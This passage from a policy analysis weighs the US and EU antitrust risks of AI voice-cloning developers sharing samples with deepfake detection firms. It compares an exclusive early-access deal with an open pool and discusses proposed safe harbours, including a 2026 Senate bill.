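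Developers have a commercial reason to be careful with a pool, because competitors could use the detector's training samples to train their own generators, a practice called distillation. A pool could reduce this risk by supplying only detection firms, which would promise not to train generators on the samples or pass them to anyone who might. That would also keep each developer's unreleased work away from its competitors.

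### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from legal action if they stay within stated limits. American companies lost some safe harbours, called "safety zones", when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors (DLA Piper, 2026). In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance and suggested data sharing as a possible subject. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies don't appear to have published replacement guidelines yet.

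Congress is considering a broader solution. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which has a companion bill in the House. The Act would let companies exchange information, data and assistance about specified AI security risks, including theft of AI models by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself dangerously.

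Fraud and deepfakes are not on the list. A cloned voice that tricked a power company into shutting down part of the grid might qualify, but a typical bank fraud wouldn't. A company relying on the exemption would also have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose, which could be difficult if it used the samples to improve a product it sells. The bill wouldn't protect boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

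The bill would also protect agreements to delay AI models, if the companies notified the Department of Justice beforehand. This idea has become much more controversial since September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors slow AI development together. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Trump administration has taken a similar view, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

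These objections are weak against sharing samples, which doesn't require anyone to release fewer products. They may still make it harder to pass a bill that covers both. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

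### An exclusive early-access deal

Suppose a voice-cloning company gives one detection firm its new model three months before launch and promises not to give it to any other detection firm. The model accounts for 40% of cloned-voice fraud. The partner firm catches 95% of that model's fakes and rival firms catch 80%, while all of them catch 90% of fakes from other models. Out of 100 fraudulent cloned-voice calls, the partner catches 92 and each rival catches 86.

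A difference of six calls could win the partner some customers. But its rivals can buy samples on launch day and catch up within a few months, and the promise may have encouraged the partner to spend money testing an unfinished model. So an American court would probably accept the deal under the rule of reason. If the generator accounted for only 5% of the fraud, the difference would be less than one call in 100, and any harm would be hard to show.

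The deal looks much worse if it lasts five years and the developer's terms of use forbid everyone else from training on its output, because rivals can't lawfully catch up by buying samples. American courts rarely condemn an exclusive deal that closes off less than about 30% to 40% of a market, but the companies could argue for years about what the market is. Rivals can still get most of what they need if the market is synthetic speech in general, but none of it if a detector needs this generator's speech in particular. Courts are usually reluctant to treat one company's product as a separate market, which would help the developer.

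Exclusive partnerships elsewhere in AI have raised similar concerns. Regulators worry that cloud companies might favour the AI developers they have invested in. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that there is enough competition between cloud providers to make this unlikely. This argument is weaker for voice samples, because another company's samples may not contain the traces that a detector needs to learn.

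EU rules automatically exempt many vertical agreements if neither company has more than 30% of its market. The rules were written mainly for sales of goods and services, so they may not fit a licence to train on recordings. A dominant developer would also have to consider Article 102, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position.

### A pool open to every qualified detector

Suppose several developers send samples to an independent body, which passes them to any detection firm that meets published conditions. The pooled samples contain no prices, customer names or release plans, and the developers never see each other's contributions. Each developer remains free to give detection firms more than the arrangement requires.

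Although this is an agreement between competitors, it would be hard to show that it harms competition. The developers learn nothing that would help them coordinate prices or launches, and small detection firms get material that only large ones might otherwise collect. In the EU, the developers could also argue that the agreement meets the four conditions of Article 101, since banks would get better detectors and the restrictions would be few. Competing developers already cooperate in comparable ways. For instance, OpenAI uses Google's watermark. The EU Code of Practice also invites companies to set up a joint detection service, though following a voluntary code doesn't exempt them from competition law.

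Most of the remaining antitrust risk comes from deciding who can join the pool. In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued several antivirus companies and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, claiming they had conspired to shut out testers that didn't follow the organisation's standard. NSS Labs later dropped the case, but a detection firm refused access to the pool could make a similar claim. The body should base its conditions on security and accuracy, explain each refusal and allow appeals. It shouldn't let established detection firms decide whether to admit their competitors.

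The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1985, when a cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A pool that became the only practical source of commercial voice samples would need better reasons than the cooperative did for excluding anyone.

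Fraud reports need separate handling. The body can pass each report to the developer of the generator involved. But if it sent a suspected customer's name to every developer and they all agreed to refuse service, that would be a joint boycott, possibly of an innocent person.

| | Exclusive early-access deal | Open pool |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Other detectors can't get samples they need | Developers coordinate, or the pool unfairly rejects a detector |
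| What increases the risk | A popular generator, a long exclusive period, a ban on training by others | Sharing release plans, joint bans on customers, conditions set by established firms |
| What reduces it | A short period, or the same offer to other detectors | An independent operator, published conditions, an appeal |

The open pool carries less antitrust risk than the exclusive deal, at least when the developer has a popular generator. The exclusive deal deliberately denies the partner's competitors access to what the developer shares, while the pool harms competition only if someone breaks or misuses its rules. A non-exclusive deal between one developer and one detector probably carries less risk than either.

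The pool's main weakness is that it can't easily provide early access, because samples from an unreleased model reveal something about release plans even without a stated date. Each developer could instead decide independently when to offer early access and make the same confidential offer to every qualified detector, without telling its competitors. Samples from released models could still go through the pool.

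Companies that want more certainty can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The process often takes months, according to Just Security. That is too slow for an urgent warning about a new threat, but reasonable for a pool that its members expect to run for years.
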